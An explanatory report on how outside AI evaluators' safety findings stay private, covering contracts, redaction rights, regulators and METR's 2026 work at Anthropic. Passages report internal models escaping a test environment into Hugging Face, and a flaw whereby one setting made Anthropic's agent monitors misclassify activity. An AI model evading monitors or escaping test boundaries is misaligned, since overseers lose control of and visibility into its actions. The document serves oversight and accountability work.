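# Safety findings that AI evaluators share privately with developers

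## What a private safety finding is and how it reaches a developer

Companies that build advanced AI models often let outsiders test them before release. The testers look for ways a model could do harm. For example, they check whether it can break into computer systems or help a novice make a biological weapon, whether it deceives the people supervising it, and whether its safeguards hold against users who try to get around them. Some of their findings appear in public documents, but others are shared only with the company.

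A *developer* is a company that builds AI models. An *evaluator* is a person or organization outside the developer that tests its models or reviews its safety practices. A *finding* is an evaluator's specific statement that a model, safeguard or practice has a safety problem. A finding is *private* if the evaluator told the developer about it and it appears in no public report. A private finding is *unrecorded* if there is no lasting written record of it, for example because the evaluator raised it only on a call.

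Evaluators have a legitimate reason to tell developers what they find. *Early lessons from evaluating frontier AI systems*, by the AI Security Institute, the British government's testing body, lists feedback to developers as one of the main reasons to test, because a company that learns which attacks beat its safeguards can strengthen them. But nobody outside the company can tell afterward whether it acted on the findings.

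### Who the evaluators are

Two of the best-known evaluators, METR and Transluce, are nonprofits. METR (Model Evaluation and Threat Research) studies whether developers are on track to lose control of their most advanced AI agents. It has run pilot risk assessments with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon. It is funded mainly by donations and takes no money from AI companies, though they give it a good deal of free use of their models. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes the lab as a nonprofit that studies model behaviour and builds open tools for doing so. A third organisation, Apollo Research, specialises in studying scheming, which is a model's covert pursuit of aims that its developer did not intend.

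Commercial firms test models too. According to a comparison of developers by the Future of Life Institute (2025), the consultancy Deloitte supplied expert red-teamers for the biological and chemical tests of Anthropic's Claude 4 Opus. Red-teamers probe a model for dangerous abilities and weak safeguards. *Inside the scramble for trusted AI cops* (Curi, 2026) names the defence contractor Booz Allen among the many companies that evaluate AI systems for clients.

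Governments have their own testers. The UK's AI Security Institute (UK AISI), called the AI Safety Institute until February 2025, and the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation (US CAISI) both test models before release. *Frontier AI Auditing* (Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues, 2026) credits them with finding safety problems that developers then fixed before launch. Government testers can also draw on national security knowledge that private testers lack.

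Some of these groups have financial and personal ties to the companies they test. OpenAI's *Strengthening our safety ecosystem with external testing* (2025) states that the company offers to pay all its outside assessors, that some decline, and that payment never depends on the result. AI companies and safety officials told Curi that the research community has always been small and close-knit; one Anthropic employee had recently left to join METR. People who know each other this well can easily raise a concern in a quick message.

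In November 2026 some evaluators also agreed to carry out *embedded assessments*, evaluations in which outsiders work inside a developer with access to its internal systems, staff and documents. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* names four organisations: METR, Transluce, Apollo Research and Goodfire, a company that studies the inner workings of models. Transluce's pilot lasts six weeks. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) describes a team of six who will spend four months at OpenAI.

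### What an evaluation produces and where the public reads about it

The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI) runs automated question sets, has models work as agents on multi-step tasks, has experts probe them by hand, and compares how well people do a task with and without a model's help. Its lightest round of testing takes one to two weeks, including quality checks and reporting, and its heaviest can take several weeks. The tests produce scores, transcripts and testers' notes. A finding is a judgement that someone draws from these, for instance that a model stops refusing a request if the user keeps asking. The institute considers the science too young for tests to certify a system as safe, so the public cannot infer a problem from the lack of a certificate.

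Some evaluators review a developer's tests without running the model themselves. Before OpenAI released its gpt-oss models, whose weights anyone can download, it wanted to know how dangerous they could become if a malicious actor retrained them. Few outsiders had the computing infrastructure to run that experiment, so OpenAI asked outside evaluators to review its methods and results instead. A review like this produces findings about the developer's practices, such as measuring the wrong thing or measuring it badly.

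The Frontier Model Forum's *Third-Party Assessments* (2025), a report from an industry association of developers, describes both kinds of work and adds another role, in which outsiders contribute expertise or labor to the developer's own testing. These outsiders are close to temporary staff. Their findings can go straight into the company's internal assessment without anyone expecting a separate public report.

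The public normally reads about results in the *system card*, which a developer publishes with a model to describe its tests, risks and safeguards. The developer writes the card and decides what to include. In a survey by the Future of Life Institute (2025), OpenAI said it reports outside testers' findings in its system cards "where possible and relevant".

Evaluators also publish their own reports, and those working with OpenAI do so after the company has reviewed the reports for confidentiality and accuracy. METR's *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* links to a list of its evaluations and marks those it made in partnership with a developer, such as a September 2026 evaluation of Claude Opus 5.5. Apollo Research's *Scheming research* page summarises what Apollo contributed to particular system cards. Developers occasionally describe a problem in a separate post, as OpenAI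 (2026) did in August after two outside testing partners identified incidents in which a model's activity had spread beyond the intended boundaries of a cybersecurity test.

### An invented example

In a hypothetical case, an evaluator runs 200 long conversations with an unreleased model, and a safeguard fails in 12 of them. She mentions this on a call with the developer a week before launch. The developer releases the model on schedule, and the system card does not mention the failures.

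Twelve failures in 200 conversations is a rate of 6 per cent, but with a sample of that size, the true rate for similar conversations could plausibly be anywhere between about 3.5 and 10 per cent. Anyone checking the figure a year later would need the transcripts, the exact version of the model, the length of the conversations and the evaluator's rule for what counted as a failure. The developer's staff get very little of this from a phone call, and they will probably remember only that the safeguard occasionally fails in long conversations.

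### Four routes out of public view

The evaluator in the invented example used the shortest route, a remark on a call. A chat message works in much the same way. Such conversation is part of good evaluation practice, and the Frontier Model Forum advises that reviews of a developer's whole safety argument work best with repeated feedback between the reviewers and the company. Testers also share early results this way for practical reasons. According to the Future of Life Institute's (2025) review of pre-deployment testing, outside testers gave Anthropic summaries of their initial findings so that it could reproduce them and compare them with its own investigations. Many findings shared at that stage will turn out to be bugs in the test, and a real problem may go unnoticed among them.

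One exchange of this kind is public only because the tester described it to a reporter. He wanted to test whether models could exploit serious, unpublished software flaws. To do that responsibly, he said, his team would have to buy information about such flaws for $50,000 to $100,000 each. *The people testing AI for danger can't keep up* (Axios, 2026) reports that one developer dismissed the concern and told him its model could find new flaws by using the open internet. His complaint was about the cost of proper testing, so it is at best a borderline finding.

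A confidential written report is the more formal route. In 2026 METR assessed the risk of losing control of models at Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and OpenAI. According to Neal & Leroy (2026), the law firm that advised METR on the project, METR produced private reports for each company alongside its first public *Frontier Risk Report*. A finding that appears only in a company's report is private.

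Comments on drafts are harder to trace. If an evaluator objects to a weak argument in a draft risk report and the developer rewrites the passage, the published version is better but does not show that anyone objected. Readers do not learn that the developer had been ready to rely on the weaker argument, or that it took an outsider to catch the problem.

Developers and evaluators can choose to record what changed during a review. For gpt-oss, OpenAI recorded which of the reviewers' recommendations it had adopted and why it had rejected the others. METR (2026) reviewed the part of an Anthropic risk report that argued there was very little risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models automating research and development. METR expected Anthropic to revise the report, so it published two reviews. One covered the text as it stood on 27 April 2026. The other, *Updated Review of "Risks from automated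 R&D" section*, took the expected changes into account, and an appendix set out how the two reviews differed, so readers can see how METR's opinion changed with the text.

The last route is *redaction*, the removal of a passage from a report before publication. Transluce has *editorial control* over the report on its OpenAI pilot, meaning the final say over its content and conclusions, but OpenAI will see the text in advance and may ask Transluce to remove intellectual property and other non-public information. Readers can tell that a passage was removed if the editor leaves a black bar or a note in brackets, but not if the editor closes up the gap.

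### Details, existence and records

Withholding the details of a finding conceals much less than withholding the fact that it exists. In the invented case, the developer left the finding out of the system card. It could have written that an outside tester had found a safeguard less reliable in long conversations, and withheld only the prompts that broke it. That disclosure would have been of little use to an attacker, but a hospital or school considering the model would at least have known what to ask about.

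The evaluators embedded at OpenAI retain some rights to say publicly that information is missing. Transluce may state whether OpenAI's restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions. Apollo Research has what it calls "meta-transparency" rights to explain the conditions and limits of its work. However, Transluce cannot publish results about models that OpenAI uses only internally, so the public may never hear of those findings. A safety committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board will receive the complete, unredacted version.

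The evaluation itself can also be secret. METR (2026) sorts its information into six levels of confidentiality. At the most restricted end, only the researchers directly involved know which developer's unreleased model they are testing and when, and they discuss it by codename. During that time, outsiders can't ask about the results because they don't know about the test.

A finding may be private only temporarily. The principles that OpenAI published for outside assessors in September 2026 include time to fix findings before publication, according to *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026). A finding that is private in launch week may be public some months later.

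A private finding may or may not be recorded. A confidential report is private, but it has a date and an author, and a board or a regulator could ask to see it. A remark on a call lasts only as long as the people who heard it remember it. Chat messages last until the company's settings delete them, and only people with access to the channel can look them up. If the invented evaluator had followed her call with a half-page email giving the count, the model version and a link to the transcripts, the public would have read the same system card. But someone could have checked the finding, and the developer could not later have said in good faith that it never received it.

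Embedded assessments will probably make the recording problem more pressing, since people who share an office pick things up in conversation. OpenAI seems to expect this. NPR's *OpenAI announces new AI safety program; researchers worry it won't be enough* (2026) reports that the company has a process for giving assessors statements about things they have learned informally. The article also reports that if an employee who is not on a pre-approved list contacts Apollo's assessors, the assessors must bring OpenAI in before any substantive discussion, and that none of the assessors can read the company's internal Slack messages.

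### What evidence there can be

Nobody knows how often cases like the invented one happen, and any percentage is a guess. Researchers cannot count findings shared in unrecorded conversations, and many of the people who took part in those conversations have signed confidentiality agreements.

What is known comes partly from cases that someone disclosed later. These are a skewed sample, because they became public only when a tester decided to talk or a developer decided that publishing was wise. Contract terms are more systematic evidence of what a developer may hold back, but they reveal little about what it has held back. The public also rarely sees these terms, according to Brundage and colleagues, who observe that developers usually grant deep access through one-off contracts.

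Studies of public reports make up the rest of the evidence. *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?* (2025) compared developers' reports of their chemical and biological tests and found room for improvement in every one. All of them gave few examples of test material and little detail about elicitation conditions, meaning the prompts, tools and settings that testers used to draw out a model's abilities. Such gaps might conceal a bad result or might only mean that the writer was short of time. Brundage and colleagues write that public information rarely reveals "whether negative findings were softened or withheld". A researcher who graded the system card in the invented case could mark it down for vague descriptions of its tests but would have no way to discover the 12 failed conversations.

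## Why evaluators and developers keep findings off the record

In the invented example, the evaluator may have had good reasons to phone rather than write, and the developer may have had lawful reasons to leave the failures out of its system card. Silence can protect the public, for instance by keeping an attack from spreading, but it can also protect the evaluator's access or the developer's reputation. Often several reasons apply at once, and an outsider usually can't tell which was decisive.

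### Doubt, haste and dangerous details

Early results are often wrong. Suppose the evaluator had run only 20 conversations when she made her call, and the safeguard had failed in 2 of them. The true failure rate could plausibly be anywhere from about 3 to 30 per cent, and both failures might come from a bug in her test. She would be unwise to publish the result before the developer's engineers had looked for the cause.

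Real investigations involve the same uncertainty. In the summer of 2026, METR and Redwood Research, another AI safety nonprofit, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the company's internal models had escaped a test environment and broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) describes the limits of that visit. The evaluators could not query the model involved, and they had to ask OpenAI how it had put together the data they were reading. There was so much material that they delegated much of the analysis to AI agents, which were often unreliable. Evaluators in that position should check a suspicion with the company's staff before calling it a finding.

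Launch dates also push evaluators to report findings by phone. A call takes ten minutes, whereas a written report has to wait while colleagues check the numbers and perhaps a lawyer checks the wording. If the model ships on Friday, the call may be the only warning that arrives in time. This does harm when nobody writes the finding up afterwards because the same few people have started on the next model. Brundage and colleagues count only a small number of specialised private evaluators, many of which concentrate on particular risks.

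Evaluators and developers also fear spreading a usable attack, because a precise account of how a safeguard failed can serve as instructions for beating it. Evaluators have their own material to protect too, as Bucknall, Trager and Osborne (2025) argue in *Ensuring mutual privacy is necessary for effective external evaluation*. Their test questions may contain hazardous information, such as details about cyberattacks. If a developer sees the questions, they may end up in its training data, and a model could then score well without being any safer. An evaluator may therefore withhold the questions even from the developer, which then receives a conclusion it can't easily reproduce. These are good reasons to withhold prompts and test sets, but not to conceal that a safeguard failed.

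### Access and money

Inspectors of banks and nuclear plants have a legal right of entry, while AI evaluators mostly depend on developers to invite them. This is starting to change. Charnock and colleagues note that an Illinois law, SB 315, requires large developers to hire an outside auditor every year. But developers can still choose the auditor.

In *The AI Eval Political Economy*, a commentary on the incentives around testing, Leicht argues that because developers control access and system cards, evaluators can be suspected of collaborating in the companies' public relations. A developer that dislikes a report could give the evaluator fewer days of testing next time, or an earlier version of the model, instead of banning them. It is hard to establish how often this happens because a developer can decline to renew access without giving a reason.

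The best evidence on money comes from *Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?*, a study from the 2026 International Conference on Machine Learning (ICML). It traced every evaluation cited in 75 public system cards to the organisation that ran it and to that organisation's funders. Developers ran 68 per cent of the 519 evaluations internally, which leaves about 166 run by others. The same outside evaluators kept appearing across developers, and some received money from developers whose models they helped to evaluate. The funding came from a small set of philanthropic, corporate and government sources, and was significantly more concentrated than would be expected by chance.

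The researchers could map only the relationships that evaluators and funders disclose, so an undisclosed payment would not appear. The number of evaluations is a poor measure of effort, since a quick benchmark run and a month of expert testing may each count once. A funding link doesn't show that the funder changed or suppressed a finding. The study establishes that the outside evaluators that appear in system cards are few and share funders. This is a reason to worry about their independence, but it doesn't show how often they keep findings off the record.

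A deal that Anthropic announced in September 2026 shows how an evaluator's interests can become tied to a developer's. Stanciuc (2026) reports in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator* that the consulting firm Accenture will place evaluators inside Anthropic, and that each company expects to invest at least $1 billion over five years. Anthropic will pay for the evaluation work directly. It said in the announcement that pooled or government funding would be better, but that neither exists yet. Accenture is also the largest user of Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool, so it would have a commercial relationship to protect even if someone else paid for the testing. No standards yet define what embedded evaluators must report.

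Tech Policy Press' *A Plan to Fund Independent Assessments of General Purpose AI* proposes that frontier developers pay into a common assessment fund. An evaluator's future pay would then depend less on whether its findings pleased a developer. This would solve only part of the problem, because developers would still control access to their models.

### A calculation in which silence wins

An evaluator who cares only about safety could still decide not to publish a finding. The following numbers are made up to illustrate the reasoning.

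Suppose an evaluator has five findings. If she publishes them, outside pressure raises each one's chance of being fixed by 0.3, so she expects to gain 5 × 0.3 = 1.5 fixes. However, there is a 0.2 chance that the developer responds by ending her access. She expects that access to lead to 12 future fixes, so the expected loss from publishing is 0.2 × 12 = 2.4 fixes. She therefore expects 0.9 more fixes if she keeps the findings private.

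If evaluators adopt a shared standard and all publish on the same terms, a developer that drops one of them for publishing will gain little by inviting another. If this cuts the chance of losing access to 0.05, the expected loss falls to 0.05 × 12 = 0.6 fixes, and publishing yields 0.9 more expected fixes than keeping findings private. The two choices yield the same number of expected fixes when the chance of losing access is 1.5 ÷ 12, or 0.125.

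The answer depends on what happens after she loses access. If a replacement evaluator would secure half of the 12 future fixes, the expected loss at the original 0.2 chance of losing access is only 1.2 fixes, and she should publish even without a shared standard. Evaluators may tend to underestimate their replacements.

The model also treats every fix as equally valuable, although one repair to a safeguard against biological weapons could matter more than a dozen minor ones. It leaves out anyone who benefits from publication without a fix, such as a hospital that chooses a different AI system or a rival developer that finds the same flaw in its own. It also leaves out the harm done when someone uses a published attack. It assumes she must publish everything or nothing, when she could publish a summary and keep the prompts private.

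The calculation probably also gets the risk wrong, because it uses 0.2 for every finding. The most embarrassing findings are likely to put access at greatest risk, and they are often the ones the public most needs. The calculation also covers only one decision, but she will face the same choice next year, with another 12 fixes still to come. If she reasons this way every time, she may never publish, and the developer will come to expect her silence.

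A shared standard could also fail because, while testing is largely voluntary, a developer that dislikes the terms can choose not to invite any evaluators. The drop from 0.2 to 0.05 depends on customers, investors or governments penalizing developers that do this.

### What developers want to protect

Describing a finding properly often means describing the system. Readers may need to know which version of the model the evaluator tested, which safeguards were on, and perhaps how the company trained it. Bucknall and colleagues list these among the details that developers may want to keep private. Competitors could copy a training method, and attackers could study a safeguard. A precise description of the version might also reveal changes made after training, so Bucknall and colleagues suggest giving each version an arbitrary label that identifies it without describing it.

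Outside access also creates security risks. *Developing a Framework for Secure Third-Party Access to Frontier AI* (Hurel, Glantz and Cuthbert, 2026) draws on three workshops and consultations involving 39 experts, including evaluators and AI developers' staff. It found that nobody had mapped these risks well, so developers restrict access and evaluators lack the information they need. The risks it identifies include theft of the model, stolen login credentials and access that continues after a test has ended. Google supported the project, which may have helped put developers' worries at the centre, but the worries are reasonable.

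Trade secrecy is a much stronger reason to withhold some findings than others. A rival could profit from learning how a company trains its models, but would gain little from learning that a safeguard failed in 6 per cent of long conversations. Charnock and colleagues accept redactions that protect sensitive information, but not those that hide a finding merely because it is unfavourable to the developer.

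Protecting the developer's reputation is an understandable reason to keep findings private, but it is harder to defend. Charnock and colleagues imagine an evaluator who discovers that a monitoring system the developer had publicly vouched for missed unauthorised activity by AI agents. Publishing this would embarrass the developer and might give someone grounds to sue.

### Papers that courts and agencies can demand

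Courts and agencies can force a company to produce documents that it never meant to share, a process known as *compelled disclosure*. After a data breach at the bank Capital One, a security consultant wrote a report on what had gone wrong, and a federal court later ordered the bank to hand it over. Charnock and colleagues cite the case as a warning that an AI evaluator's work could be disclosed in the same way.

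On 30 September 2026, the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, confirmed that it was investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other AI companies (CBS News, *FTC investigating Anthropic, OpenAI and other companies over potential AI risks*, 2026). Two weeks later it sent civil subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, a spokesperson confirmed (CBS News, *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents*, 2026).

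*The FTC demanded documents from AI giants over recent safety incidents* (Curi, 2026) reports that the agency's demands, each more than 50 pages long, covered security incidents and safeguards as well as marketing materials and privacy policies. Investigators could use these documents to compare what a company told its customers with what it knew. A confidential report from an evaluator could be important evidence. If it warned that a safeguard was unreliable, and the company advertised the safeguard a month later, the report's date would help show that the company already knew.

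On 26 October the FTC went further and demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (Curi, 2026) adds that individuals at other AI companies had received such demands too. Anthropic was pitching its stock market listing to investors that day. The company had said the investigation could lead to significant costs and changes in the design of its models.

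Regulators can also seek evaluators' own files. *FTC probe into OpenAI and Anthropic could force executives to testify* (Constantin, 2026) cites a CBS News report that the FTC planned to request information from METR. *FTC probes OpenAI, Anthropic, and METR* (Capelouto and Gold, 2026) also names METR as a subject of the investigation. METR has written private reports on four developers, so a demand to METR could conceivably expose findings about companies that have received no subpoena.

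Writing less down protects developers less than it seems to. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–1* allows the FTC to send a demand to anyone who may hold relevant documents or information. The agency can require written answers and oral testimony under oath, and it can ask a court to enforce the demand if someone refuses to comply. Witnesses can object on grounds such as legal privilege, but they can't refuse to testify just because no document exists. An investigator can ask the engineer who took the evaluator's call what the evaluator said. A year later, the engineer may remember the warning but forget the fix, which leaves the developer worse off than if it had kept a dated record of both.

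Handing a document to the FTC doesn't automatically make it public. The U.S. Code's *Title 15—Commerce and Trade § 57b–2* exempts papers that the agency obtains by compulsion from freedom-of-information requests. The FTC may still give them to Congress, share them with law enforcement agencies that promise to keep them confidential, and use them in proceedings against the developer. So developers are realistic to fear that a written finding could help an agency bring a case.

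Charnock and colleagues recommend that contracts cover such demands. An evaluator who receives one would tell the developer, unless the law forbids it, and would ask for confidential treatment where it is available. That would limit who sees a finding without discouraging anyone from recording it.

### What confidentiality makes possible

Some findings would not exist without confidentiality. In March 2026, a METR staff member spent three weeks attacking the systems Anthropic uses to monitor its internal AI agents. The tester found that changing one setting caused Anthropic's software to misclassify agents' activity, which made the monitors much less likely to check it. METR called the flaw "highly non-obvious" to anyone without specific knowledge of the company's infrastructure. A tester with access only to the public model would have had little chance of finding it.

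Evaluators need engineers to explain where they think a system is weak, as well as access to the system itself. Engineers will be more careful if they expect their words to appear in a public report. Charnock and colleagues expect employees to tell on-site evaluators things informally that they would not put through documented channels, including concerns they have not raised with management. Employees would soon stop sharing such things with an evaluator who published all of them.

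Private reporting may also speed up repairs, because an engineer can start work before lawyers and press officers have agreed on a statement. If the flaw METR found had been made public before it was repaired, anyone running an agent inside Anthropic, and possibly the agents themselves, could have learned how to avoid the monitors.

Confidentiality may also give evaluators more access. A developer that invites evaluators in takes on legal and reputational risks that a secretive competitor avoids. If every finding became public immediately, the most open company could look like the most dangerous one. Charnock and colleagues warn that this could lead fewer developers to take part and those that do to allow less access. Evaluators would then find fewer problems for developers to fix.

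These arguments strongly support a period of secrecy and protection for what individual employees say. They support keeping a finding private for years after the developer fixes the problem much more weakly, and they don't justify leaving it unwritten. METR's work at Anthropic shows that evaluators can have frank access and still publish, since METR later published an account with sensitive details redacted.

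### How aviation protects people who report problems

Aviation has tested confidential reporting for half a century. In December 1974, TWA Flight 514 hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington after the pilots and air traffic control misunderstood each other, killing all 92 people on board. Six weeks earlier, a United Airlines crew had made the same mistake and narrowly missed the mountain. According to NASA (2021), the United pilots reported the incident to their company, but no mechanism existed for sharing the warning with other airlines.

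The Aviation Safety Reporting System (ASRS) began in April 1976. Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and others use it to report near misses, hazards and their own errors. The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) says that it funds the system and NASA runs it. According to an article from AOPA, an association of aircraft owners and pilots, having NASA run the system separates the people who report lapses from the people who police aviation.

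To protect people who submit reports, NASA removes the names of people and companies, and the FAA offers limited immunity from FAA penalties. NASA's *ASRS Program Overview* lists some of the conditions for immunity. The FAA must not have found the person in violation of the rules in the previous five years, and the person must prove that they sent NASA a written report within 10 days of the violation, or of the date they knew or should have known about it.

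Analysts screen and anonymise the reports, then NASA puts selected ones in a database that anyone can search. It also sends out alerts about urgent hazards. The system has received more than 2 million reports, with about 100,000 arriving each year before the pandemic (NASA, 2023). According to NASA, it has never revealed a reporter's identity, and by 2017 it had received over 1,485,000 reports and issued over 6,350 alerts, or roughly one alert for every 230 reports.

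These figures come from the agency that runs the programme. They show that people trust it enough to use it, and that information reaches others who can act on it. The number of crashes it has prevented would be very hard to measure, and these figures don't measure it. Still, 2 million reports are good evidence that people will admit to mistakes if someone protects them from punishment.

A pilot who reports an error is often admitting their own mistake, and immunity removes much of the fear of punishment. Immunity is of little use to an evaluator reporting on a client, because she has broken no rule. She fears instead that the developer will not invite her back. Unlike a pilot, who will keep flying whether or not the airline liked the report, she needs the developer's permission to see the next model.

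Anonymity would not help an evaluator much, because the developer knows whom it gave access to. Removing the developer's name from a finding often would not disguise it, because there are so few frontier developers, and would make the finding less useful. A warning about a confusing approach to an airport is valuable to every crew that lands there, whichever airline reported it, but a hospital that hears about an unreliable safeguard needs to know which model has it.

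ASRS also differs from private AI reporting in what it keeps secret. NASA conceals who made a report but publishes much of its content, whereas an AI developer knows who made a private finding and the public doesn't learn what it was. The United crew's 1974 report is a closer parallel because it never went beyond the company. ASRS is therefore good evidence for protecting people who report problems, but poor evidence for telling only the company involved.

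The 10-day rule might be easier to adopt. It gives pilots who fear punishment a reason to report errors quickly in writing, because their immunity depends on it, whereas developers and evaluators who fear a subpoena have a reason to discuss findings by phone.

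## Agreeing publication rights before testing starts

An evaluator usually has the most bargaining power before signing the contract. Neither side knows yet what the tests will find, so the developer can agree to a fair publication rule without having a specific embarrassing result to protect. If a safeguard then fails in, say, 12 of 200 test conversations, the developer's lawyers will read the contract with those failures in mind.

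### What each clause protects and how it can bury a finding

Most of the other clauses are exceptions to the confidentiality clause, which forbids the evaluator from sharing what she learns at the developer. This clause protects unreleased models, training methods and engineers' candid remarks. But if it defines confidential information so broadly that it includes her own results, she can't publish them. For example, a clause covering "all non-public information about the model" would include the 12 failures found by the invented evaluator, since they aren't known outside the company.

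Advance review lets the developer read a draft before the evaluator publishes it, which catches mistakes. For instance, an engineer might notice that someone had switched the safeguard off during 5 of the 12 conversations reported as failures. But if the contract sets no time limit, the developer can keep reviewing until the model is obsolete. The developer can also argue for wording that keeps a finding in the report but makes it vague, such as changing "failed in 12 of 200 long conversations" to "showed some variation in extended use".

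A developer's right to redact protects details such as the prompts that broke a safeguard. If the permitted grounds are vague, it also lets the developer suppress findings, because almost any result can count as commercially sensitive. Some contracts instead let the evaluator disclose only what the developer has approved. METR's *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* followed a similar process, in which the companies approved the non-public information that METR could disclose and METR then wrote the public version. If the developer doesn't reply, the information stays private under an approval rule, but the evaluator can publish it under a redaction rule with a deadline.

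A right to approve the whole report gives the developer much more control. It protects the developer when an inexperienced evaluator has misunderstood the system or included confidential information without noticing. But it also lets the developer refuse approval without identifying anything wrong with the report, or offer approval in exchange for a milder conclusion.

An embargo forbids publication before a certain date or event, which gives engineers time to repair a safeguard before attackers read about it. If the embargo ends with an event that the developer controls, such as fixing the problem, the developer can keep the finding private forever by never fixing it. Setting a calendar date, as software security researchers do, avoids this.

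When an evaluator has editorial control, readers can be confident that the developer didn't write the conclusions. That assurance is worth less if the developer can remove the evidence. For example, the evaluator might be allowed to say that a safeguard is unreliable but not to publish its failure rate. A sceptical reader would then have little reason to believe her over the developer.

Evaluators also need the right to describe the limits of their access, including what they asked for, what the developer refused and what it cut. These descriptions rarely reveal secrets. Without them, readers can't tell whether an evaluator who "found no serious problems" examined the whole system or half of it. The descriptions can become boilerplate, though, and if every report contains the sentence "some information has been withheld", readers can't tell which reports leave out something bad.

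### Promises and negotiations in autumn 2026

OpenAI told the Future of Life Institute in 2025 that it decided which outside findings were relevant enough for its system cards. It said evaluators could publish their own reports, but only after OpenAI had reviewed them.

In September 2026 the heads of Anthropic and OpenAI promised evaluators more generous terms. According to Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews, a fight over what gets made public* (2026), Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, said that outside evaluators should have the right to publish key findings "without editorial control" by the company. OpenAI agreed within days that assessors should have "editorial independence". Its chief executive, Sam Altman, also promised evaluators "employee-like access" to internal systems, NPR reports. Amodei's promise leaves open who decides which findings are "key".

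On 18 September the AI Evaluator Forum, a coalition that includes METR, responded by publishing a letter that set out conditions. Its signatories included the computer scientists Geoffrey Hinton and Stuart Russell. According to The News International's *OpenAI, Anthropic open their doors, watchdogs want full access* (2026), the signatories asked that evaluators be free to publish their results, safe from retaliation, and able to reach the company's board. They also asked that evaluators have the same access as the company's own assessors, and that each company bring in evaluators with different specialities.

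On 13 October, Reuters, citing two anonymous people familiar with the talks, reported that Anthropic and OpenAI had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish. The sources described a fear that evaluators working inside one company would carry its secrets to a rival. One said the parties had discussed having company employees watch the evaluators work, and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time.

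Both measures would protect trade secrets but could also reduce the number of findings. An engineer is less likely to admit a weakness with a colleague sitting beside the evaluator. Someone who works at only one company also can't notice that its monitoring is worse than a competitor's. A third person told Reuters that the information needed to judge a model's risk can overlap with what the companies consider crucial intellectual property. If so, even a developer acting in good faith will sometimes want to redact the most important evidence.

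According to two sources in a Reuters report, summarised in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* (Stan, 2026), Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control over what evaluators publish until at least 5 October. By 8 October, one of the sources thought Anthropic's talks with some evaluators had progressed. Anthropic replied that this description did not fit all of its work. It said that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish, but that it keeps a right to review and approve reports by new firms while they learn how its models work. OpenAI said that it did not want to approve whole reports, that it usually removes secret details, and that evaluators can disclose when it has made large cuts.

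This account relies on anonymous sources and deserves some caution, but Anthropic confirmed part of it in its reply. Its right to sign off newcomers' reports covers the whole report, at least for a time. Anthropic had announced its partnership with Accenture less than a month earlier, so Accenture may be one of the firms affected. An approval right over newcomers' reports is easier to defend if the contract says when it ends, for example after two reports or six months.

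OpenAI's reply raises a different problem, because the size of a cut is a poor guide to its importance. A report might lose forty pages of training details and keep every conclusion, but it would lose the finding if the sentence "the safeguard failed in 12 of 200 conversations" were cut.

Two days after the Reuters story, Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive employee-like access and that METR would publish the results of its risk assessments. Anthropic argued that it could not publish everything relevant to safety itself, because some of the information could help malicious actors and some, such as details of computing power or training, is commercially sensitive. Evaluators would see this information and share "evidence and reasoned conclusions" about the risks.

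EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026) reports that Anthropic says it can't veto METR's findings but can require redactions within predefined categories of sensitive information. Anthropic also decides whether a passage falls within a category. Agreeing the categories in advance is better than giving the developer a general right to cut, but a developer that applies the categories itself can interpret them too broadly.

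Anthropic compared the arrangement with resident bank examiners, who work inside the banks they oversee. Bank examiners' reports are normally confidential too, but the public accepts this partly because examiners work for a regulator that can order a bank to change. METR has no such power, so publication matters more for its work than for a bank examiner's. Anthropic aims to propose by 15 December how governments could support embedded evaluators.

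### What Anthropic cut from METR's November reports

Two reports on Anthropic that METR published on 5 November show how a redaction right works in practice. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) concerns how far AI is speeding up the company's own research. Anthropic could redact any non-public information. That is broader than the predefined categories in the October terms, possibly because METR did this work under an earlier agreement. In return, METR could disclose whether Anthropic redacted anything and whether any finding depended significantly on what it removed.

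METR could freely share its highest-level conclusions about risk. But Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative for those conclusions, and described the cuts as "aimed at removing confidential information that could accelerate other AI developers". METR published a table of the important evidence it could and could not discuss. It had trouble describing some redactions because a clear description would have revealed the sensitive information.

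METR's second report, *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), came with the same rights. METR agreed with Anthropic that the risk of catastrophe from Anthropic's models as of 15 July was low, but thought it plausible that the models had already crossed Anthropic's early warning threshold. This unwelcome conclusion appeared in the report even though Anthropic had a right to redact. That is decent evidence that the terms protect such conclusions, though it comes from one evaluator with an unusually strong reputation.

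The right to compare a developer's private and public statements also proved valuable. *Twice as Fast, Mostly Redacted* (Brinsa, 2026) describes two versions of Anthropic's risk report. In the public version, released in August, Anthropic acknowledged that AI had sped up its work considerably, "but not yet by a factor of 2". In the private version, Anthropic gave a central estimate just below two, which it thought was more likely too high than too low, and also wrote that "it seems plausible we do exceed this factor of 2 overall".

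METR calculated from the private figures that one leading indicator implied a 1.97-fold acceleration. Anthropic's public sentence was consistent with that number, but a reader could easily have taken it to mean that the company was well short of doubling its speed. METR suggested that "roughly two" would have been more informative. An evaluator allowed to publish only its own test results could not have pointed this out.

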